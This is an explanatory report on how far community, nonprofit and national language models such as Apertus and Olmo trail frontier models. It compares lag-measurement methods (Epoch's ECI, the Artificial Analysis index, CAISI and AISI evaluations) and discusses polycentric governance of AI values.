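# Community, nonprofit and national AI models: how far they lag the frontier, how much they are used, and whether they affect AI values

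## Which models these are and what is being measured

Community, nonprofit and national AI models are language models that universities, charities, states or groups of volunteers build outside the large technology companies. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. After this expensive first stage, its makers train it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and handle disputed subjects in a particular way. Whoever does this second stage, called post-training, has a large influence on the values the model expresses. Nearly everyone who uses an AI assistant today uses one that a company post-trained.

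Whether community, nonprofit and national models matter depends partly on how far they trail the frontier and how much people use them. The frontier here means the most capable models publicly available at a given date, nearly all of them commercial. Neither measurement settles the harder question of whether a model that few people use can still affect the values that AI systems express in general.

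### A public model and a commercial one

The clearest example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its funding was mostly public. EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, lists more than 10 million hours of chip time on the centre's supercomputer and funding from the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, with the telecoms company Swisscom as the main outside partner.

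*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) also describes a Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles set out what the model should value and draw on constitutional principles such as neutrality and federalism. Much of the charter would suit any chatbot, such as the instructions to be accurate and prevent harm. Other clauses are recognisably local, such as those telling the AI to build consensus rather than promote winner-take-all outcomes and to prefer decentralised solutions. To train Apertus to follow the charter, the Swiss team collected several candidate answers to each contentious question, had another language model grade every answer from 1 to 9 against the charter's full text, and trained Apertus towards the answers with higher grades.

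OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders have some input. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a research team asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to delicate prompts, and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, the team drafted changes to the Spec, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

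OpenAI consulted the public rather more than the Swiss team behind Apertus did. The Swiss team surveyed 163 residents about charter articles it had already written. Agreement averaged 97.3%, excluding undecided respondents, but this is less impressive than it looks because few people will tell a researcher that a chatbot should be inaccurate or rude. The main difference between the models is who makes the final decisions and what dissatisfied outsiders can do about them. Anyone can download Apertus with its data, code and charter and train a version on other principles. ChatGPT users can adjust a good deal, but within hard rules that only OpenAI can change.

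### Openness and governance

"Open" describes how much of a model its maker publishes. People can use a closed model only through its maker's service, and its weights (the trained parameters) are secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the maker may withhold other parts. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others can check how it was built or rebuild it.

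In practice these are ranges on a scale. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which has many components and which no instrument can measure directly. They score fifteen features under availability, documentation and access. Their example of a misleading label is Llama, which Meta markets as open source while publishing little beyond the weights. Openness does not measure how good a model is, so Kalra (2025) introduced separate performance classes alongside the openness scores.

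None of this establishes who governs a model, meaning who decides what it should value and can change that decision. The governor may be a company, a nonprofit, a state body or a self-organised community. The European Open Source AI Index's published criteria cover data, weights, code, papers and licences, but not control over the model's behaviour.

The main noncommercial models come from research organisations, governments and volunteers. Olmo is made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle. EuroLLM, from the European research project UTTER, covers all the official languages of the EU. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia, and builds recent versions by further training models from Google and Alibaba. BigScience,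 a workshop of more than a thousand volunteer researchers, published BLOOM in 2022. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on a chat server, made Pythia, a family of models for studying how language models learn. Qwen and DeepSeek are corporate models, made by the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

| Who governs | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The models behind ChatGPT | Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama | SmolLM (Hugging Face) |
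| Nonprofit | – | – | Olmo |
| State or public institution | – | Falcon, SEA-LION | Apertus, EuroLLM |
| Community | – | Bielik (SpeakLeash, Poland) | BLOOM, Pythia |

Some of these placements are debatable. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, coordinated BigScience, and the training ran on a French state supercomputer. EleutherAI has since become a nonprofit.

The two distinctions tend to go together. In August 2026, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's openness index ranked Apertus, BLOOM, Olmo and Pythia in the top ten of more than 120 systems, and Qwen in the bottom ten. But there are exceptions. SmolLM, made by the company Hugging Face, came fifth, while Bielik, made by Polish volunteers, was in the lower half, one place below Falcon. On another openness index, launched by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 67,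 compared with 89 for the leader, Olmo. Nvidia publishes a lot about those models but still decides what they should value.

Companies make most open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models and names 24 makers to sort them by region. Ai2 is the one clear charity among them. InternLM belongs to a public laboratory in Shanghai, OpenBMB has roots in Tsinghua University, and the rest are companies. The list omits the makers of Apertus, EuroLLM, Falcon, SEA-LION, BLOOM and Pythia. Headline figures for how far "open models" trail the frontier, or how much traffic they carry, are therefore about Qwen, DeepSeek and their competitors.

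The word "community" can also be misleading. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost download share to unaffiliated developers, community organisations and Chinese companies. But many of these developers are intermediaries, who compress or adapt a base model that somebody else trained. Among models from the year to August 2025, the account with the most downloads (16.4%) was lmstudio-community, which repackages other makers' models for a desktop application. Compressing a Qwen model to fit on a laptop leaves the values it got from Alibaba's training roughly unchanged.

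### Why many independent makers might be better than a few

The argument for having many makers with their own rules is older than AI. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues disagreed with reformers who wanted to merge the overlapping local governments of American cities into single authorities. They thought the apparent chaos might be an order with many centres. Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) later defined a polycentric system as one where many decision-makers hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to "determine, enforce and alter" legal relationships, and none has a monopoly.

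His wife Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on shared resources, gave the best-known reason for wanting such a system. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, she treats every change of rules as an experiment that may fail. If one agency regulates all the fisheries along a coast and each change of rules has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the whole coast suffers one time in ten. With three independent authorities, all three fail together only 1 time in 1,000 (her printed text has 1 in 100, which would be right for two). The average amount of failure stays the same, and the chance that at least one of the three fails rises to about 27%. The advantage is that the whole coast rarely fails at once, and the other authorities can copy whichever rules worked.

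She adds that local tyrannies do less harm where people can leave, so a second centre also gives those who dislike the first an alternative. *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (Ostrom, 2009) says the main advantage of such an approach is experimentation at many levels, with results that people can compare.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) applies the argument to AI. It holds that a handful of scientists largely dictate the character and values of frontier models, and proposes spreading that authority over many overlapping bodies, though it concedes that hardly anyone has tried such institutions at scale. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek are already independent centres, and users can switch between them, which covers part of what the Ostroms wanted. The Ostroms also wanted the people affected to make some of the rules. In Elinor Ostrom's definition, citizens organise the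 authorities themselves, which customers of a software company do not do.

A more damaging objection, made by Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017) in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, is that the usual accounts of polycentric governance pay little attention to power. The Ostroms' fishing communities differed in size, but no harbour supplied the boats for all the others, whereas the corporations that produce AI base models come close to doing so. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which also adopts the polycentric view, grants that these corporations can shape everything others build on their models. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, define the concept as many centres under an overarching set of rules. Maine's lobster fishermen, one of Elinor Ostrom's cases, run their own territories harbour by harbour while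 state law protects the breeding stock. The analogy is weaker for language models because they have few such overarching rules.

For the theory to apply, a maker must meet two conditions to count as a centre. First, it must be able to set and change its rules without another body's permission. A body that meets this condition is a self-governing centre. Second, someone outside it must use its model, copy its methods or behave differently because the model exists. Otherwise, others can't learn anything from the experiment.

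Apertus meets the first condition, though less clearly than its charter suggests. The Swiss team wrote the charter, can amend it, and trained the model from scratch on a Swiss machine. Since version 1.5, of July 2026, the document has been the Apertus Charter, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), a post by Public AI, the group that offers the model to users abroad. But the team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to interpret the charter and grade answers to contentious questions. For ordinary questions it used a grader that another Chinese company, Skywork, had built on Meta's Llama.

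How much this matters is unclear. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the Qwen grader by testing whether it gave lower marks to answers that had been deliberately made worse using Qwen itself. The test shows that the grader can detect bad answers, but not whether Swiss citizens would share its standard of neutrality. The fisheries arithmetic also works only to the extent that the centres do not copy each other's mistakes.

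SEA-LION's team has even less control, because its models build on ones that Google or Alibaba pretrained. A team that has the weights can still retrain them however the licence allows. Communities that want to govern a model can therefore start from a corporate open-weight one, even though no community governs the original.

### Lag, score gap, usage share and value environment

Lag is the number of months since frontier models were at a given model's current level. If a model scores 50 on a test today, and the best model available ten months ago scored 50, its lag is ten months. The score gap is the difference in points between the model and the best model on the same date. If today's best model scores 65, the gap is 15. When frontier models improve faster, a model that stays ten months behind will have a growing score gap. Converting a score gap into months depends on the choice of test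 and on the curve used to represent frontier scores over time.

Usage share is the fraction of tokens, downloads, users or spending that goes to a model. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, in which AI companies count input and output. One download may serve a whole company for a year, while another may be an automatic software test that nobody reads, so a usage share means little unless the reader knows which of these four things was counted.

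The value environment is the set of values that the AI systems people use express, weighted by how much people use each. For a single trait one can write it as a sum. Take how often a model declines to pick a side on a disputed referendum, call that frequency v for each model, and let u be the model's share of use. Then

E = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …

Suppose a public model declines 90% of the time, all the others decline 40% of the time, and the public model has 0.1% of use. E is then 40.05%, so the public model raises E by 0.05 percentage points, even though it behaves very differently from the rest.

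By this calculation a small model has very little effect, so any claim that it matters has to rest on something other than its direct share. Developers of larger models might adopt its data or methods, or its share might be high in one place. CSCS (2026) reports that Apertus powers an in-house translation service for the canton of Ticino and that Bajour, a Basel news outlet, uses it in the newsroom. People in those offices may encounter AI values quite different from the global average. The average also doesn't show whether someone who dislikes the common answer can switch to another model.

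Capability and use need to be measured separately because neither predicts the other well. Lambert and Brand find that Chinese open models lead American ones by less in test scores than in adoption. They suggest this is because people tend to pick the best model available, so a small advantage in quality can become a large one in use. If that is right, a public model with even a short lag could lose most of its potential users. But models far behind the frontier can also be widely downloaded, because they are cheap and run on ordinary machines. In Lambert and Brand's counts for February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, drew about as many downloads as the models of six companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, combined.

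Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said at the release of version 1.5 that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". For such a project, lagging the frontier matters mainly because it drives users away, and how many leave depends on what they need. A canton that will not send confidential papers to a commercial provider may well accept a weaker translation model.

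## How a capability gap is turned into months

Testers estimate a model's lag in months from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers, such as science questions or software bugs to repair. They put many benchmarks on one scale, then find the date when frontier models performed as well as the model does now. Both steps involve choices that change the answer a lot. Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, range from two to eight and a half months.

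Almost all of this work concerns corporate open-weight models. Besides DeepSeek and Qwen, the main ones in 2026 are Kimi and GLM, made by the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai respectively.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Once every strong model scores 98% on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, while most older models score close to zero on a new and harder one. Models are also tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models despite these problems, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

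Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the score of a model with any given capability. In its basic form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Take an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. Models at 170 and 180 should score 98% and 99.8%, so this benchmark barely separates them, although they are as far apart as the models at 140 and 150.

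A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. This works because different models have taken some of the same tests. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 let the program place all three tests on the same scale.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Ten points should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index began, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete half the time. The research group METR measures that length by how long the tasks take humans. The benchmark scores behind the index come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and a model needs scores on at least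 four benchmarks to get an ECI.

The program fits all results together, so new ones can change the scores of old models. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2, almost six points below GPT-5. By May 2026 it scored 147.3, less than three points below, though neither model had changed. ECI scores from different months therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Epoch AI's lag calculation

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the index to estimate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far, then found the latest date on which the best frontier model was not significantly better than it. Each day's lag was the time since that date, and they averaged the daily lags.

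An ECI score is an estimate that depends on which test results happen to exist. Edwards and Emberson therefore used a bootstrap to decide when the old frontier model was "not significantly better" than the open-weight one. They drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, with replacement, so that some scores appeared more than once and others dropped out, and then refitted the whole index. They repeated this many times. If the open-weight model beat the old frontier model in at least 5% of the refitted indexes, they counted it as having caught up.

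They also paired the comparisons, always taking both scores from the same version. If one version leaves out several hard coding tests, both models' scores may rise while the difference between them hardly changes. Comparing the open-weight model's score in that version with the closed model's score in another would make the shared rise look like a difference between the models.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models. A model could lose in 940 of 1,000 versions and still count as having caught up. The rule also shortens the measured lag for models with little testing, because their scores vary more between versions, which makes it easier to reach 5%.

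By this method the average lag was four months. The average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The October average covered almost three years, from January 2023, while the May average covered five months, and the scale changed in between. The extra month of lag in the May figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

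A cruder conversion divides the score gap by the speed of the frontier. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The sum is then

8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

The same five months of data give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method. The lenient and strict rules differ by two months, which at the trend rate is a little over two ECI points, roughly the gap the 5% rule allows.

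### Working out single lags by hand

Epoch AI's tables can also be used to work out the lag of a single model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it has an ECI of 151.6 in the May table. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months, when it was released. The table is not in date order, so finding the first closed model means checking all the earlier ones, including expensive variants. The closest were GPT-5 (August 2025), with 150.0, and GPT-5 Pro (October 2025), with 150.3 in the September table.

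The lag then grew by a day every day, as it does until somebody releases a better open-weight model. On 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had reached 6.3 months. An average over days, like Epoch AI's, will be higher than an average over new releases, but people often compare the two as if they were the same.

The 5% rule has the opposite effect. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of the versions, the lag would start only on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro, and would be 4.3 months at release. The confidence intervals of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap heavily, but this doesn't show whether Kimi K2.6 meets the 5% threshold, because the test is paired.

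There is a good reason to be lenient, though. Under a strict rule, a small change in score can change the estimated lag by months. In the May table, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, which is 0.06 points less than GPT-5. Its lag at release was therefore eight months, because GPT-5 came out eight months earlier. In the September table, GLM-5.1 scored 150.85, ahead of both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and the same calculation with the same release date gives 4.6 months. A statistical threshold also has a cutoff, but a difference of 0.06 points is too small to count as a gap.

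The Substack post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three ways to measure the time gap: counting from the closed model that scores just above, counting from the one that scores just below, or comparing smooth trend lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't favour either side, but accepts that they hide sudden changes. For Kimi K2.6, using Epoch AI's September scores, counting from the model above (Gemini 3 Pro) gives 5.0 months and counting from the model below (GPT-5 Pro) gives 6.4. Epoch AI's trend line for the closed frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level around the end of August 2025, which gives 7.6 months.

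The trend line gives the longest lag because it kept rising between August and mid-November 2025, while closed models hardly improved. By 13 November it was more than three points above the best model that existed. Comparison with actual models is better for finding the age of an equally good closed model, and trend lines are more useful for forecasting.

The table gives the lag at release for some of the best open-weight models of the past two years. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model with a higher score and the release of the open-weight model. All scores are Epoch AI's September scores.

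| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model above it | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 6.9 |
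| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 Mar 2026 | 4.4 |

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service and scheduled the release of the weights for late July, so the lag was slightly longer for the downloadable version.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The other widely used scale is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of current benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applies the same kind of rule to it, counting from the earliest closed model with at least the same score. On 17 June 2026, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, about half its 6.9-month lag on the ECI. The difference is larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lagged by 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 8.5 months on the ECI.

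The choice of benchmarks is probably part of the reason. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, repeated the exercise on 18 individual benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs. The lag of open-weight models on the headline index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, but their average lag across the 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, notes that much of the models' improvement was in coding.

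Artificial Analysis also changes its index as old benchmarks become too easy, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reported that in April 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 57 on version 4.0, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and GLM-5.1 scored 51. In June, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 both scored about 51 on version 4.1. Comparing GLM-5.2's new score with the old ones would make it look six points behind GPT-5.4 and no better than GLM-5.1.

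To avoid this, yaroslavvb used version 4.1 scores for every model, including those from 2023. But nearly all old models do badly on today's hard tests, so it is difficult to tell them apart by score. yaroslavvb had to exclude one early model, Solar Mini, because version 4.1 ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time. The same problem may explain the largest lag in yaroslavvb's data, 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. On the ECI, which keeps the older benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 was 3.4 months behind.

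### Public and private benchmarks

A model's score on a public benchmark can overstate its ability if developers train it on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark or fail to remove the benchmark's answers from the training data. Epoch AI warns that this seems more common with open-weight models than with closed ones, so its estimates of the lag may be too short.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that it lagged the frontier by about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both then about two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was closest to GPT-5.

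CAISI's method is a close relative of the ECI. It treats models as students and every single benchmark question as an exam question, and the probability that model i solves question j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the question's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, without a separate slope for each benchmark. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also ran the models itself and committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

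In mathematics and science, V4 Pro was close to the frontier. It scored 97% on one set of competition problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have mostly not seen, it scored 46% against 79%. Overall, V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about twelve times V4 Pro's.

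The ECI, which CAISI has no part in, also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5. This is a reason to trust CAISI's figure, even though an American agency testing a Chinese model has an interest in the result. The agreement is also puzzling, because the ECI relies largely on public benchmarks, which models can be tuned to. It suggests that tuning is not the only reason V4 Pro looks so good on some lists.

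The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*, by the people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, compares the lag on nine public benchmarks with the lag on eight private ones. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. For instance, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. From about 110 such measurements, the post estimates that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

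The estimate of 8 to 10 months could be somewhat too long. People who run private benchmarks often use open-weight models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on some private tests, since OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The post nonetheless speculates that the gap is larger on real work than on any benchmark, because the big closed laboratories get more feedback from paying customers.

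### Cybersecurity and furniture

Lags in a single domain are often longer than the four-month average. In October 2026, Barry used a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models look at 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points, although a test with only three pieces of furniture is weak evidence.

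The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed figures on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a longer lag on longer tasks. On 70 single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, where the model has to plan and carry out up to 32 steps by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the second result because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to keep going on a long task.

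The table collects the lags of two models under the different methods.

| Measure | Source | DeepSeek V4 Pro (months) | GLM-5.2 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | CAISI | about 2 | – |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks | AISI | 7 or more | just under 7 |
| Sixteen benchmarks in five domains | CAISI | about 8 | – |
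| ECI, first closed model above | Epoch AI's scores | 8.5 | 6.9 |

These figures all measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now reached. They leave out everything closed models can do that no open-weight model has matched yet. For example, GLM-5.2's lag of four to seven months takes no account of the jumps in cybersecurity that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were some of the largest AISI had recorded. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, those models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Nobody can convert that difference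 into months until an open-weight model closes it.

### Whether the gap is closing

The sources disagree on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index has fallen since its peak in December 2024, but that peak rests on the old models that version 4.1 ranks worst. The lag on AISI's cyber tests fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven, which is better evidence because the same institute ran the tests throughout. The LessWrong post, however, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The ECI lags calculated above support this finding, since R1 was about a month behind and no model in the table has come as close since.

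In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis give the most optimistic account. They argue that using one set of benchmarks for all years is a mistake, and they test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era.

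The trend rests on only three eras, and it depends on which closed model opens the latest one. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the start of the agent era, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is not a halving. Kimi K3 also outscores Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work.

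Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted curves to METR's task lengths and estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months. The length of the longest task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla estimates that the doubling time for open-weight models is 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year.

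Such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin extended the line for the headline Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, mainly to show how misleading that line was. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how long open-weight models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores. He found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, which is short by the standards of 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

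Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo at Ai2, wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. He was surprised that it was not growing, given how much more money the American laboratories have. Of the competing claims, I think his fits the evidence best, though recent lags have mostly been six months or less.

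### What the figures leave out

Closed laboratories have models they have not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5. If makers of open-weight models publish sooner after training, the lag between releases is shorter than the lag in what laboratories can build. The difference doesn't matter to someone choosing a model, because nobody outside a laboratory can use its unreleased models, but it does matter for claims about who is ahead in research or how much warning the public gets.

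A single index can also hide a weakness. V4 Pro is within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in unfamiliar software work. Lambert advises against averaging across tests at all when reporting Olmo's results. That is sound advice for a user with a particular job in mind, because a model that lags by four months overall may lag by one month, or by ten, on that job.

Finally, a lag cannot be calculated for a model without enough test results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026 and still had no ECI when Epoch AI did its May calculation. This did not affect the result, because the calculation uses only the best open-weight model on each day, and DeepSeek V4 Pro later scored lower than Kimi K2.6. Missing scores matter more for models that are never the best. Epoch AI's September data include several early Falcon models but neither Olmo nor Apertus, so the lags of those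 two have to come from other tests.

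## How far behind nonprofit, national and community models are

Noncommercial models trail the frontier by more than corporate open-weight models do, but there is little evidence on how much more. Apertus was probably about two years behind when it came out in September 2025. K2 Horizon, a much stronger national model from Abu Dhabi, was at least six months behind at its release in September 2026. Olmo's scores support only an upper limit on its lag, of a little over two years.

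K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The university's announcement, MBZUAI (2026), describes six models, from 0.9 billion parameters (small enough for a watch) to 375 billion. IFM's earlier models include K2-V2 and K2 Think V2. None of these is related to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, despite the similar names.

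The scores in the table come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 is much harder than version 4.0, so K2 Horizon's 18 is a far better result than Olmo 3.1's 13.9.

| Model | Maker | Released | Parameters (billions) | Index score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | Sept 2025 | 70 | 7.7 (version 4.0) | about 2 years |
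| Olmo 3 32B Think | Ai2 | 20 Nov 2025 | 32 | 12.1 (version 4.0) | 27 months at most |
| K2-V2 | IFM | 5 Dec 2025 | 70 | 10 (estimate, version not stated) | 10 months to 2 years |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Ai2 | 12 Dec 2025 | 32 | 13.9 (version 4.0) | 27 months at most |
| K2 Think V2 | IFM | Jan 2026 | 70 | 11 (estimate, version not stated) | – |
| K2 Horizon | IFM | 3 Sept 2026 | 375 | 18 (version 5.0) | 6 months or more |

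EuroLLM-22B and Apertus 1.5 are not in the table because neither appears on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which covered more than 250 models in late October 2026. EuroLLM's developers report that their model scores 69.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 67.9% for Apertus, which has three times as many parameters, and 80.1% for Olmo 3.1. MMLU is too easy to measure the distance to the frontier well. Artificial Analysis has dropped even MMLU-Pro, MMLU's harder successor, because the best models were scoring about 90%.

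### Where the scores and lags come from

Artificial Analysis no longer shows a score for Olmo or Apertus, and its *Openness Index* lists both with a blank intelligence column. Websites that copied its data still show the old scores, which are 13.9 for Olmo 3.1 (LLMBase's *ai2 Models*), 12.1 for Olmo 3 (Design for Online's *AllenAI*) and 7.7 for Apertus (CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct*).

None of the three sites gives the index version, but Olmo 3.1's score of 13.9 fits version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. It can't be a version 3.0 score, because LLMBase lists Olmo's results on the ten tests in that version, and their unweighted average is about 38. On version 4.0, GPT-5.2 scored 51, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, scored 42, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

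Those figures give a score gap of 37 points for Olmo 3.1 and 43 for Apertus. Converting these gaps to months would require version 4.0 scores for the closed models of 2023 and 2024. The closest substitute, yaroslavvb's collection of version 4.1 scores, does not distinguish well between those older models.

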